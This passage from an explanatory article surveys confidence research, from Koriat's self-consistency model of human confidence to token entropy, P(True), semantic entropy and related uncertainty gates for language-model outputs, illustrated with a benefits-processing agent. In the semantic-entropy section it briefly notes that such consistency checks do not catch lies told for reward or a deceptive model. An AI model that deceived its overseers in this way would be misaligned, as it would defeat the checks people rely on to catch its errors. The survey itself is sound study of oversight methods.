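However, agreement does not fully explain confidence. Koriat matched the 13 misleading questions with 13 ordinary ones that had majorities of about the same size. Students were more confident in the majority's answer than in the other one by 15.8 percentage points on the ordinary questions, but by only 4.8 points on the misleading ones. If confidence depended on agreement alone, the two gaps should have been similar, so correctness seems to have affected confidence too. Thirteen questions are also a small basis for a general law, although Koriat found the same reversal with foreign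 words, and Brewer and Sampaio found it with memory for sentences.

### How agreement could produce confidence

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes a mechanism for questions with two possible answers:

1. The question brings a few considerations to mind. They may be facts, associations, images or hunches, and they come from a larger pool that people with similar experience share.
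2. Each consideration favours one of the answers, and all of them count equally.
3. The person chooses the answer that more of the considerations favour.
4. Confidence reflects how one-sided the sample was. By then the person has mostly lost sight of the individual considerations and remembers how much conflict and effort the choice involved.

Koriat measures one-sidedness as 1 − √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of sampled considerations that favour the chosen answer. In a sample of seven, the score is 1 if all seven favour that answer, 0.65 if six do and about 0.51 if four do.

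Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A, and that each person samples seven. Then 87% of people will choose A. Among them, 38% will have at least six of their seven considerations supporting their answer, compared with 3% of the people who choose B. So the majority will be more confident than the minority, even though everyone drew from the same pool and followed the same steps. These figures are the same whichever answer is right. About 99% of the people with such one-sided samples choose A, so they will be wrong if the right answer is B.

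The model also explains how quickly people answer. In a later version, the person stops as soon as three considerations in a row favour the same answer, which happens sooner when most of the pool favours one answer.

If the model is right, a person's confidence in an answer is a forecast that they would give the same answer again. Three students matched 84 pairs of foreign words on 20 occasions. As the model predicts, the more confident they were in a match the first time, the more often they repeated it. The model also extends to questions with no correct answer. People judging statements such as "Every problem has a solution" were more confident when most others gave the same verdict.

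Koriat uses this to explain overconfidence, the tendency of average confidence to exceed accuracy. On a set of 36 general-knowledge questions, students' confidence was 12.4 points higher than their accuracy. It was only 6.8 points higher than the share of other students who had given the same answer, and 12.8 points lower than the rate at which students repeated their answers. When asked how likely they are to be right, people seem to report something closer to how firmly they hold the answer.

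Nobody can observe the considerations, so parts of the model are hard to test. Koriat chose a sample size of about seven because people listed about three reasons when asked, and he assumed that many other clues are hard to put into words. The evidence supports the general pattern more than the exact numbers.

Engineers make a similar calculation from the outside when they sample a language model repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. This method has the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

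### Who chose the questions?

The best-known reply to findings of overconfidence is that researchers choose too many trick questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting made this argument in 1991. In their theory, people answer questions by using cues. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, they might consider whether each has a famous football team. People have learned from experience roughly how often each cue works, so their confidence should match their accuracy on pairs of cities drawn at random. If researchers instead select too many pairs for which the cues mislead, people should appear overconfident.

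Overconfidence shrank or disappeared in several experiments that used randomly drawn questions. Other experiments, including Griffin and Tversky's, still found it in representative samples, so question selection is probably only part of the explanation.

Koriat's results show how much the choice of questions can matter. Over all 105 questions, average confidence was about 70% and accuracy about 58%, a gap of 11.5 points. Without the 13 misleading questions, confidence would stay at 70% but accuracy would rise to 63%. The gap would shrink to 6.6 points even though the students' insight into their own knowledge would be the same. Koriat warns against concluding much about everyday life from his overall correlation, because he picked the questions to separate popularity from truth.

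The same is true of any test set for an AI system. A measured AUROC or calibration error depends on both the model and the choice of questions. Confidence will look less informative than it is in ordinary use if a benchmark keeps only the questions that models tend to get wrong, and more informative if the benchmark consists of textbook facts. An office that processes benefit renewals would learn most from testing the model on a random sample of its own cases.

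A representative sample includes misleading cases in their true proportion, but it doesn't make them any less misleading. If one renewal in 100 misleads the agent, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, far too few to show that high confidence is a bad sign in such cases. To detect that, the office would need a separate set of cases known to mislead the agent.

Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of questions explains the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and may even be underconfident on easy ones. In Koriat's experiment, average accuracy ranged from 23% to 81% across the three sets of questions, while confidence only ranged from 65% to 78%. His model predicts this because confidence depends on how far opinion is from an even split. When only 10% of people get a question right, 90% agree on the wrong answer, so confidence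 should be high for both the easiest and the most misleading questions and lowest in between. Gigerenzer and others who attribute the effect to question selection have made it disappear by using random questions, but other researchers have found it in representative sets too. Whatever the cause, a confidence threshold that works on easy cases may let through many more errors on harder ones, because confidence falls by less than accuracy.

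### Separating insight from skill

Skill at a task can look like insight into one's own knowledge, which also makes it harder to compare insight between people or between a person and a machine. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of someone who gets 80% of questions right and says "yes, I know this" every time, and so looks 80% accurate about their own knowledge.

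The AUROC avoids that problem, since constant confidence scores 0.5, but it also depends on skill. Consider an ideal observer who chooses between two equally common signals without bias and uses all the available evidence to judge confidence. Signal detection theory gives this observer's AUROC for any *d′*, which measures how well the observer tells the signals apart. With a *d′* of 1, the observer is right 69% of the time and the AUROC is about 0.66. With a *d′* of 3, the observer is right 93% of the time and the AUROC is about 0.90. The observer judges confidence perfectly in both cases. The AUROC rises because a skilled observer's errors occur mostly when the evidence is nearly balanced, and confidence is then low.

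Psychologists correct for this with meta-*d′*, the *d′* an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual *d′* gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflected all the evidence behind the choice, and a ratio of 0.7 means some of that evidence was lost. A ratio above 1 is possible if the person gathers more evidence after choosing.

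The M-ratio is limited here because it relies on signal detection theory, which treats errors as noise around evidence that favors the correct answer on average. That assumption suits most errors in a fair lineup. But on Koriat's misleading questions, the evidence itself favors the wrong answer, so someone could use all of it faithfully and be most confident when wrong.

### What the measures show for language models

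Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, calculated M-ratios for three models from 2025. Each model made at least 10,000 two-way choices on each of three tasks and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the M-ratio and then the AUROC:

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence positive or negative? | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
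| Was it spoken or written? | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Is a "the" missing? | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.55 |

All three models' confidence was clearly informative, though it didn't reflect all the evidence they had. GPT-5's M-ratio barely changed between tasks, while its AUROC changed a good deal, mostly along with its skill. The two measures can even rank results in opposite orders. Mistral-Medium had a higher M-ratio but a much lower AUROC on spoken and written sentences than DeepSeek had on positive and negative ones.

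For an uncertainty gate, the AUROC matters more than the M-ratio. Mistral-Medium's confidence about a missing "the" used a fair share of the available evidence, but there was little of it, and an AUROC of 0.55 would make a very poor gate. The M-ratio is still useful for deciding what to fix. If it is low, better confidence ratings could improve the gate, but if it is near 1, only a model with more skill at the task will help.

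The M-ratio doesn't work for tasks that aren't a choice between two options, which is most of what people give language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had reported M-ratios for open-ended trivia questions but then withdrew them, because without a two-way choice *d′* and meta-*d′* both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. Cacioli's replacement measures the percentage by which knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Across four small open-weight models, the reduction was 15% to 30% on one set of questions and 9% to 16% on another, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score.

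Even those figures depended heavily on how the answers were marked. Cacioli's automatic scorer rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence, but only 26% of another's. After a correction, the model whose confidence had appeared most informative dropped to third of the four.

Results also vary by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.81 overall, ranging from 0.70 in the humanities to 0.87 in the social sciences. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC ranged from 0.64 in science to 0.84 in applied subjects.

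On some tasks, confidence is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, as it was for Koriat's students. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, but the correlation was only 0.12. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence every time, about 88 out of 100. Koriat would expect a reversal if the obvious signs of a young writer are misleading, but the correlations alone can't establish that this was the reason.

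The closest parallel to Koriat's idea that confidence predicts whether a person will repeat an answer comes from Google DeepMind. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". On two sets of questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It was usually much better at predicting whether the model would give the answer. Token probabilities were better than stated confidence at identifying right answers (0.62 to 0.80) and usually predicted the later decision about as well.

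Part of that gap would appear if the models withheld answers they had rated low in confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. This resembles Koriat's finding that people tend to repeat answers they are confident in. It doesn't show that the model's confidence arises in the same way, or that it follows what most people or models would answer.

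*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a result that fits Koriat's mechanism badly. In Koriat's model, confidence falls mainly when considerations conflict, but the language model's stated confidence did not fall significantly when the information conflicted. It did fall by about five points when information was missing, and it separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.87. The prompt format also shifted the model's confidence by about three points, so small differences between people and machines may not mean much.

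Direct comparisons with people are few and mostly small. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which commercial models had better insight than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football games, but these experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples. In one study it cites, models struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done, but the human participants did not. Steyvers and Peters add that human confidence seems to involve a separate reassessment of the evidence, which a language model may not do unless prompted.

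In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two possible answers behaves like the evidence in signal detection theory. It did in simple visual tasks. For instance, when a model got an easy image wrong, the gap was small, as the theory predicts for a near miss. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not hold.

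The researchers had to add noise themselves to run the test, which they did by changing irrelevant details such as the positions of objects in the image. A person who sees the same picture twice gets a slightly different impression each time, but the models they tested compute exactly the same scores from the same input. Asking a model again therefore adds no new evidence, and any variation in its answers comes from random draws from the same probabilities.

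## What does token entropy measure?

Token entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are each time it chooses the next token. The formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of a token, the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is in bits. Suppose a benefits agent has written "The claimant's monthly income is $1," and four digits could plausibly come next. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely digit contributes about 0.04 bits and each of the others about 0.07, for a total of 0.24 bits. If all four digits have a probability of 0.25, each contributes half a bit and the total is 2 bits, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin.

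Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it is the same whichever one the model then writes. A related score, the negative log-probability, uses only the probability of the token written. In the first case, the entropy is 0.24 bits, while the negative log-probability is 0.04 bits if the model writes the likely digit and 6.6 bits if it writes one of the others.

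### From tokens to a whole answer

An uncertainty gate needs one score for each output, so someone has to choose how to combine the token scores. The table compares four common methods on three imaginary answers. Each routine token has the first set of probabilities above, and the model always picks the most likely option. The guess is a single token with four equally likely options.

| Score | 30 tokens, no guess | 30 tokens, one guess | 100 tokens, no guess |
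|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.24 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Maximum entropy | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Probability of the whole answer | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Length-normalised probability | 97% | 93% | 97% |

A guess hardly changes the mean, even if the guess is the claimant's income. Length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the reciprocal of perplexity, has the same weakness. The answer with the guess has a length-normalised probability of 93%, so it would pass the SNAP office's threshold of 92%. The guess does lower the probability of the whole answer, from 40% to 10%, but a longer answer without any guess scores even lower.

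The maximum seems to be the best of the four only because every other token in the example is routine. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (Da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) found that when models solved maths word problems, many of the tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "For", "Given" and "Since", which open a new step and could easily have been something else. A maximum of 2 bits may therefore come from a guess about someone's income or from a choice among opening words such as "Since" and "Given".

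### Wording and content

Token entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about what to say from uncertainty about how to say it. Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France, but is equally likely to begin its answer with "The capital" or "It's". The first token has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model instead always begins the same way but is equally likely to name Paris or Madrid, the token where the city's name begins also has an entropy of 1 bit, but half the answers are wrong.

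Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled 200 answers to each question and used the token probabilities to estimate the entropy of the whole answer, which they expected to be low when the model knew how to answer. On programming problems, this measure became less useful as models got bigger. The bigger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem, so entropy could be high even when the answers were correct.

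One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), removes each token in turn and gives it more weight in the average the more its removal changes the meaning of the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) took the weights from a small model trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact. With these weights, the average AUROC of mean token entropy across 18 combinations of model and dataset rose modestly, from 0.640 to 0.678, though it fell on HotpotQA, one of the six datasets.

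### Asking for a true or false

Another remedy is to give each answer only one possible wording. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, provided that the options were lettered and the model only had to write the letter. An open question has no such options, so correct answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" divide the probability between them.

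To measure P(True), researchers let the model answer a question freely. They then show it the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). This is still a token probability, but the token stands for a judgement about the answer, so the answer's wording and length don't enter the score directly.

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated, and it was usually close to 50%. Including twenty worked examples largely fixed the calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long maths solutions than for short answers. In the largest model (52 billion parameters), answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general.

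But the model is judging its own answer, so whatever misled it may mislead it again. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were always easier to judge than answers from larger ones, whichever model did the judging. P(True) is also not reliably better than simpler scores. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), it beat the plain probability of the answer in some settings and did worse in others. Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 results also come mostly from models that had not been trained further into chat assistants, and that training can distort the probabilities.

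### Length and difficulty

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so long answers look uncertain. Averaging over tokens tends to overcorrect for this. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on translation, summaries and maths problems with the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty rose steeply with length when it was based on the probability of the whole answer, but fell with length, though less steeply, when it was based on perplexity or mean token entropy. The quality of the translations barely depended on length, so in that task both trends were distortions. A gate based on mean entropy would send too many short translations to review and too few long ones.

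They correct for length by fitting a straight line to uncertainty against length, then scoring each answer by how far it lies above or below the line. For German-to-English translation, this raised the best result from 0.48 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 means ordering translations by quality no better than chance and 1 means ordering them perfectly.

In maths, however, length helps predict errors, because harder problems need longer solutions and leave more room for mistakes. *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing log-probability by length made it worse at detecting wrong solutions. A score based only on length, which treated longer solutions as less certain, was competitive with the more elaborate methods. Vashurin and colleagues therefore add back the part of the trend that reflects quality, which requires some answers already marked by people.

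A token score can look informative when it mostly reflects how hard the question is. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, using 250 school maths problems and a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Length-normalised log-probability detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.647. The number of calculation steps in the official solution, which doesn't depend on the model, scored 0.649. An office couldn't use the step count, since it would need the solution first, but the comparison shows that the model's own probabilities detected errors no better than a simple measure of difficulty. On artificial arithmetic problems, log-probability did worse than chance in four measurements, meaning that the model tended to give its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones.

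### Spikes before reasoning errors

Token entropy is better at showing *where* a long piece of reasoning went wrong. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied competition maths solutions by a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. They split each solution into steps and had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, mark each step as valid or invalid, with people checking the labels. They counted an error as starting wherever an invalid step followed a valid one.

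Over 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the solution. Mean entropy jumped at the step where the error began, compared with the steps around it, and was higher on average in invalid steps than in valid ones. After the error, the model usually kept going, often at great length, with steps that followed sensibly from the mistake. Many of the errors were avoidable, since in more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one of several new attempts from the last valid step reached the right answer.

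They then built GUARD, a system that tries to catch the error as it happens:

1. At the start of each new step, GUARD compares the entropy of the first token with the entropies of all the tokens so far.
2. If it is above the 90th percentile, GUARD generates three short continuations. One is the model's ordinary continuation, one begins with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:".
3. GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy and discards the others.

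With GUARD, average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 36.2% to 45.0% for the small DeepSeek model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for a larger one, and from 61.8% to 71.3% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. But entropy may not account for most of the gain. GUARD also ends the reasoning, regardless of entropy, if the model writes "Wait" after using 80% of its token allowance. Without this rule, the larger DeepSeek model reached only 53.0%, less than two points above its original score. The study also did not compare GUARD with the same intervention triggered at random steps, so it is unclear how much the timing matters.

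Da Luz and colleagues come closer to testing that. Their system pauses a model at the first token with an entropy of at least 3 bits and searches for a better continuation from there. They compared this with a similar search from the beginning of the answer. Llama 3 8B improved from 28% to 35% on a hard set of maths problems but fell from 88% to 87% on an easier set. Their system also explores several partial solutions, so the two searches differ in more than their starting point.

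These triggers are a poor model for an uncertainty gate, which has to choose between outputs. GUARD sets its threshold relative to the solution so far, so even a flawless solution will have tokens above it. Triggering on a flawless solution matters little when it only adds a few hundred tokens, but much more when it takes up a caseworker's time.

### Small models with nothing to show

Some models produce almost no entropy to combine. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models with a billion parameters or fewer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model setup and dataset, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, and it was equally low for right and wrong answers. The models answered without reasoning, writing something like "A" or "Yes", and gave each token a probability above 0.999. Mudgal had planned to use the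 average entropy of the correct answers as the threshold, but that average was practically zero.

For one question, a model with half a billion parameters had to choose the best ending for a passage. The right choice was B, but the model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Sampled five more times, it answered D, A, B, D and C. A gate based on token entropy would have released the original answer as certain, although the model gave a different answer in three of the five repeats.

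The two measurements in this example are inconsistent. If D had a probability above 0.999, the chance that three or more of five samples would differ from it is about one in 100 million. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Perhaps the samples contained other words before the letter, in which case the zero applied to a different choice from the one that varied. The tests were also small, with 20 to 50 questions for each combination. The finding that right and wrong answers looked alike is based on far more data than this one question, but it also depends on how accurately the software recorded the probabilities.

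### What a low score establishes

Low token entropy means that the model was likely to write these words after the preceding text. That text includes the instructions, the documents and everything the model has written so far, and any of it may be wrong. If the claimant's new job is missing from the file, the model may be nearly certain to write "no change in income" and to approve the renewal.

A mistake can also be likely because it is common, as on Koriat's misleading questions. A model learns its probabilities from text that people wrote, so when people usually get a fact wrong in that text, the wrong answer may be the most likely continuation, without a spike in entropy.

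## What does semantic entropy add?

Semantic entropy measures whether a model gives the same answer every time someone asks, however it words that answer. This avoids the main weakness of token entropy, which also rises when a model has several ways to say one thing. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually about ten, with enough randomness for them to differ.
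2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The test takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate their entropy with the usual formula.

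When a provider hides token probabilities, a simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability.

Suppose an office asks its benefits agent ten times for a claimant's monthly income. Six answers give $1,450 in various wordings, three give $1,540 and one gives $1,400. The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They contribute 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332 bits, so the semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. If no two answers agreed, it would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

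Now suppose the claimant's new job is missing from the file, and all ten answers give the old income. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is 0 bits. An uncertainty gate would release this wrong answer at any threshold, because ten correct answers would also score 0.

### The founding experiments

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method with an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three answers is 1.36 bits, but it falls to 0.47 bits when the first two, which mean the same thing, are grouped together.

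The experiments used OPT, an early family of open-weight models, with up to 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model answered trivia questions from memory, and 0.77 on CoQA, where it answered questions about a given passage. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right. On CoQA, the averages were only 1.8 and 1.3. A claims agent reading a case file is closer to the CoQA setting, where even wrong answers varied little.

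*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, reported a larger test on six open-weight chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school maths. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final internal state. The simpler version based on shares did about as well as the full one. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because with them the models made too few errors to study, so the results describe models answering from memory.

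Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They explicitly excluded misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. Kuhn and colleagues had also warned that the method offers no protection against a deceptive model.

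Farquhar and colleagues argued that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds of error at the time. The trained classifier could in theory also detect consistent errors, but it did worse than semantic entropy. This is reasonable evidence about those models, but newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

Other writers have since left out the qualification. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for clinicians, describes an answer with low semantic entropy as more trustworthy and the method as "readily usable as a safety gate". Answers that agree are right more often than answers that don't, but that alone doesn't make them safe to release unchecked.

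### Results on newer models

Later results vary widely. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy was the best single method on trivia and biomedical questions. Pishehvar and colleagues found that it detected a small model's errors on school maths with an AUROC of 0.871, far better than log-probability did. But on artificial arithmetic, a rule based only on the length of the numbers and the number of operations did as well as semantic entropy. In *BEACON* (2026), which combines 31 signals, semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.595.

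*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank BNY, reports some of the weakest results for semantic entropy. It covers seven datasets, several of them financial. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. The samples often formed a single group even when the model was wrong. This happened for 39% of the wrong answers to ambiguous trivia questions and 99% of the wrong summaries of financial texts that contained deliberately similar names and figures.

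Part of this failure probably comes from the grouping, not from the model. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a vector of numbers and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. Two sentences that differ only in a date or an amount can have very similar vectors. A related score that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups had an AUROC of 0.750 on GPT-5.4's summaries, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy. On handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.774 and 0.500. Both scores used the same samples, so the samples must have contained differences that the grouping missed. But the related score isn't a reliable fix, since its AUROC on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries was only 0.468.

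### Choices that change the score

**Number of samples.** Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. If each sample has a 10% chance of differing from the model's usual answer, all ten will still match that answer 35% of the time. With 95% confidence, ten identical answers rule out only alternatives with a combined probability above 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 identical answers.

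Small samples also miss rare meanings, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) uses a standard correction for this on multiple-choice questions, where grouping only requires comparing letters. The correction adds (*K* − 1)/(2*M*) to an entropy in natural units, where *K* is the number of groups and *M* the number of samples. In the income example, it would raise the score from 1.30 to 1.44 bits. When all the answers agree, *K* is 1 and the correction is zero, so it doesn't help with the cases that matter most for a gate.

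The right threshold also depends on the number of samples. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the entropy of GPT-4o's programs for 175 competition problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty. An office that increased the number of samples without adjusting the threshold would send many more outputs to review.

Temperature controls how random the samples are. A low temperature makes answers agree more, including wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) found that more of the Mistral models' wrong answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless got their best AUROC at 0.5, because higher temperatures also made the answers less accurate. The best setting also depends on the task. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on semantic and token signals together. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2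 cut the classifiers' average AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous questions but raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require combining several facts.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with a small model trained to recognise entailment, which agreed with human judgements 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA. Even careful grouping can still be too fine. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different answers, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

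Grouping that is too coarse has the opposite effect. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) guards against this by rejecting any grouping that contains too loose a group. How similar two answers must be to be grouped together is partly a matter of judgement. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) set the cut-off at 0.75, based on an evaluation by native speakers, while Pawar and colleagues used values from 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the dataset. For a gate, grouping too coarsely is more dangerous than grouping too finely, because merging $1,450 with $1,540 can let an error through, whereas splitting one meaning in two causes a needless review.

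The basic method doesn't work on long answers, because two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each text into factual claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. They calculated the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was true, but the 150 claims required 2,700 new answers. Most of the method's errors came from poorly aimed questions.

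Sampling the answers usually takes most of the compute. Each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group, so grouping ten identical answers takes nine comparisons, rather than the 45 needed to compare every pair. Some researchers avoid the sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations.

The samples are worth paying for if they save more than they cost. Pishehvar and colleagues consider a gate that sends doubtful questions to a larger model. If the gate takes ten samples per question from the small model and passes on 30% of the questions, it saves money over always using the larger model only when one answer from the larger model costs more than 14 from the small one. A human reviewer costs far more than 14 small-model answers. At the prices in a 2026 study of programming tasks, ten samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost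 about 3.5 cents per task, and 300 samples cost about a dollar.

### Unclear requests and uniform programs

That study, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* by Richter and Papadakis (2026), tested an assumption behind several coding tools. The tools' designers expect a model to interpret an unclear request differently from one sample to the next, so they treat disagreement between the sampled programs as a cue to ask the user what they meant.

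Richter and Papadakis used 378 short Python tasks in versions that were ambiguous, left out a requirement or contradicted themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran the programs on the same test inputs and grouped those that always gave the same outputs, so they did not need to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Unclear requests made the programs about 2.8 times as varied on average. But in 50% to 73% of the unclear tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. In 23% to 55% of the unclear tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions. With 25 samples instead of ten, the share of ambiguous tasks in which all the programs behaved identically fell from 73% to 24% for Qwen3, but only from 60% to 53% for Claude.

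One of the original tasks asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers with text. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests expected the largest whole number. Nobody could have worked out from the description that the task's author meant whole numbers. A good programmer might have made the same mistake, but could also have asked. Because the programs agreed, semantic entropy would have been zero, which would have given an overseer no reason to ask what the author meant.

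The researchers then simulated a tool that asks the user a question whenever the programs differ, and repeats this until they agree. With GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate on ambiguous tasks rose from 36% to 51%, well short of the 76% on the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, the programs were uniformly wrong from the start, so the tool never asked anything. By the end, they were uniformly wrong in 49% of the tasks. One reason is that the questions came from differences between the programs. If two wrong programs differed only in how they handled an empty list, the user's answer would make them agree without fixing the main mistake.

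### Agreement and missing knowledge

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that agreement between samples can't reveal what a model doesn't know. An answer's probability only measures how it compares with the other possible answers. If the model scores one answer much higher than the rest, that answer gets nearly all the probability, whether the model learned it from thousands of examples or very few. In their terms, semantic entropy captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

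Farquhar and colleagues seem to claim the opposite, since they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. The two positions are easier to reconcile if ignorance can lead to either high or low semantic entropy. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its answers may vary widely in meaning, as with sotorasib, or it may mostly repeat one poor guess because no alternative is as likely. High semantic entropy can therefore be a sign of missing knowledge, but low semantic entropy doesn't show that the model has the knowledge.

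Ma and colleagues' method, Semantic Energy, uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 20 and 10 in one case, and 12 and 2 in another. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the leading token gets more than 99.99% in both cases. But its logit is much lower in the second, which they take as a sign that the model has seen less relevant training data. Semantic Energy groups the answers as before, then averages the negative logits of their tokens, so lower logits give higher energy, which means more uncertainty.

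They tested it on factual questions in Chinese and on TriviaQA. The last column covers only questions on which all the samples agreed, where semantic entropy is always zero and its AUROC is therefore 0.5:

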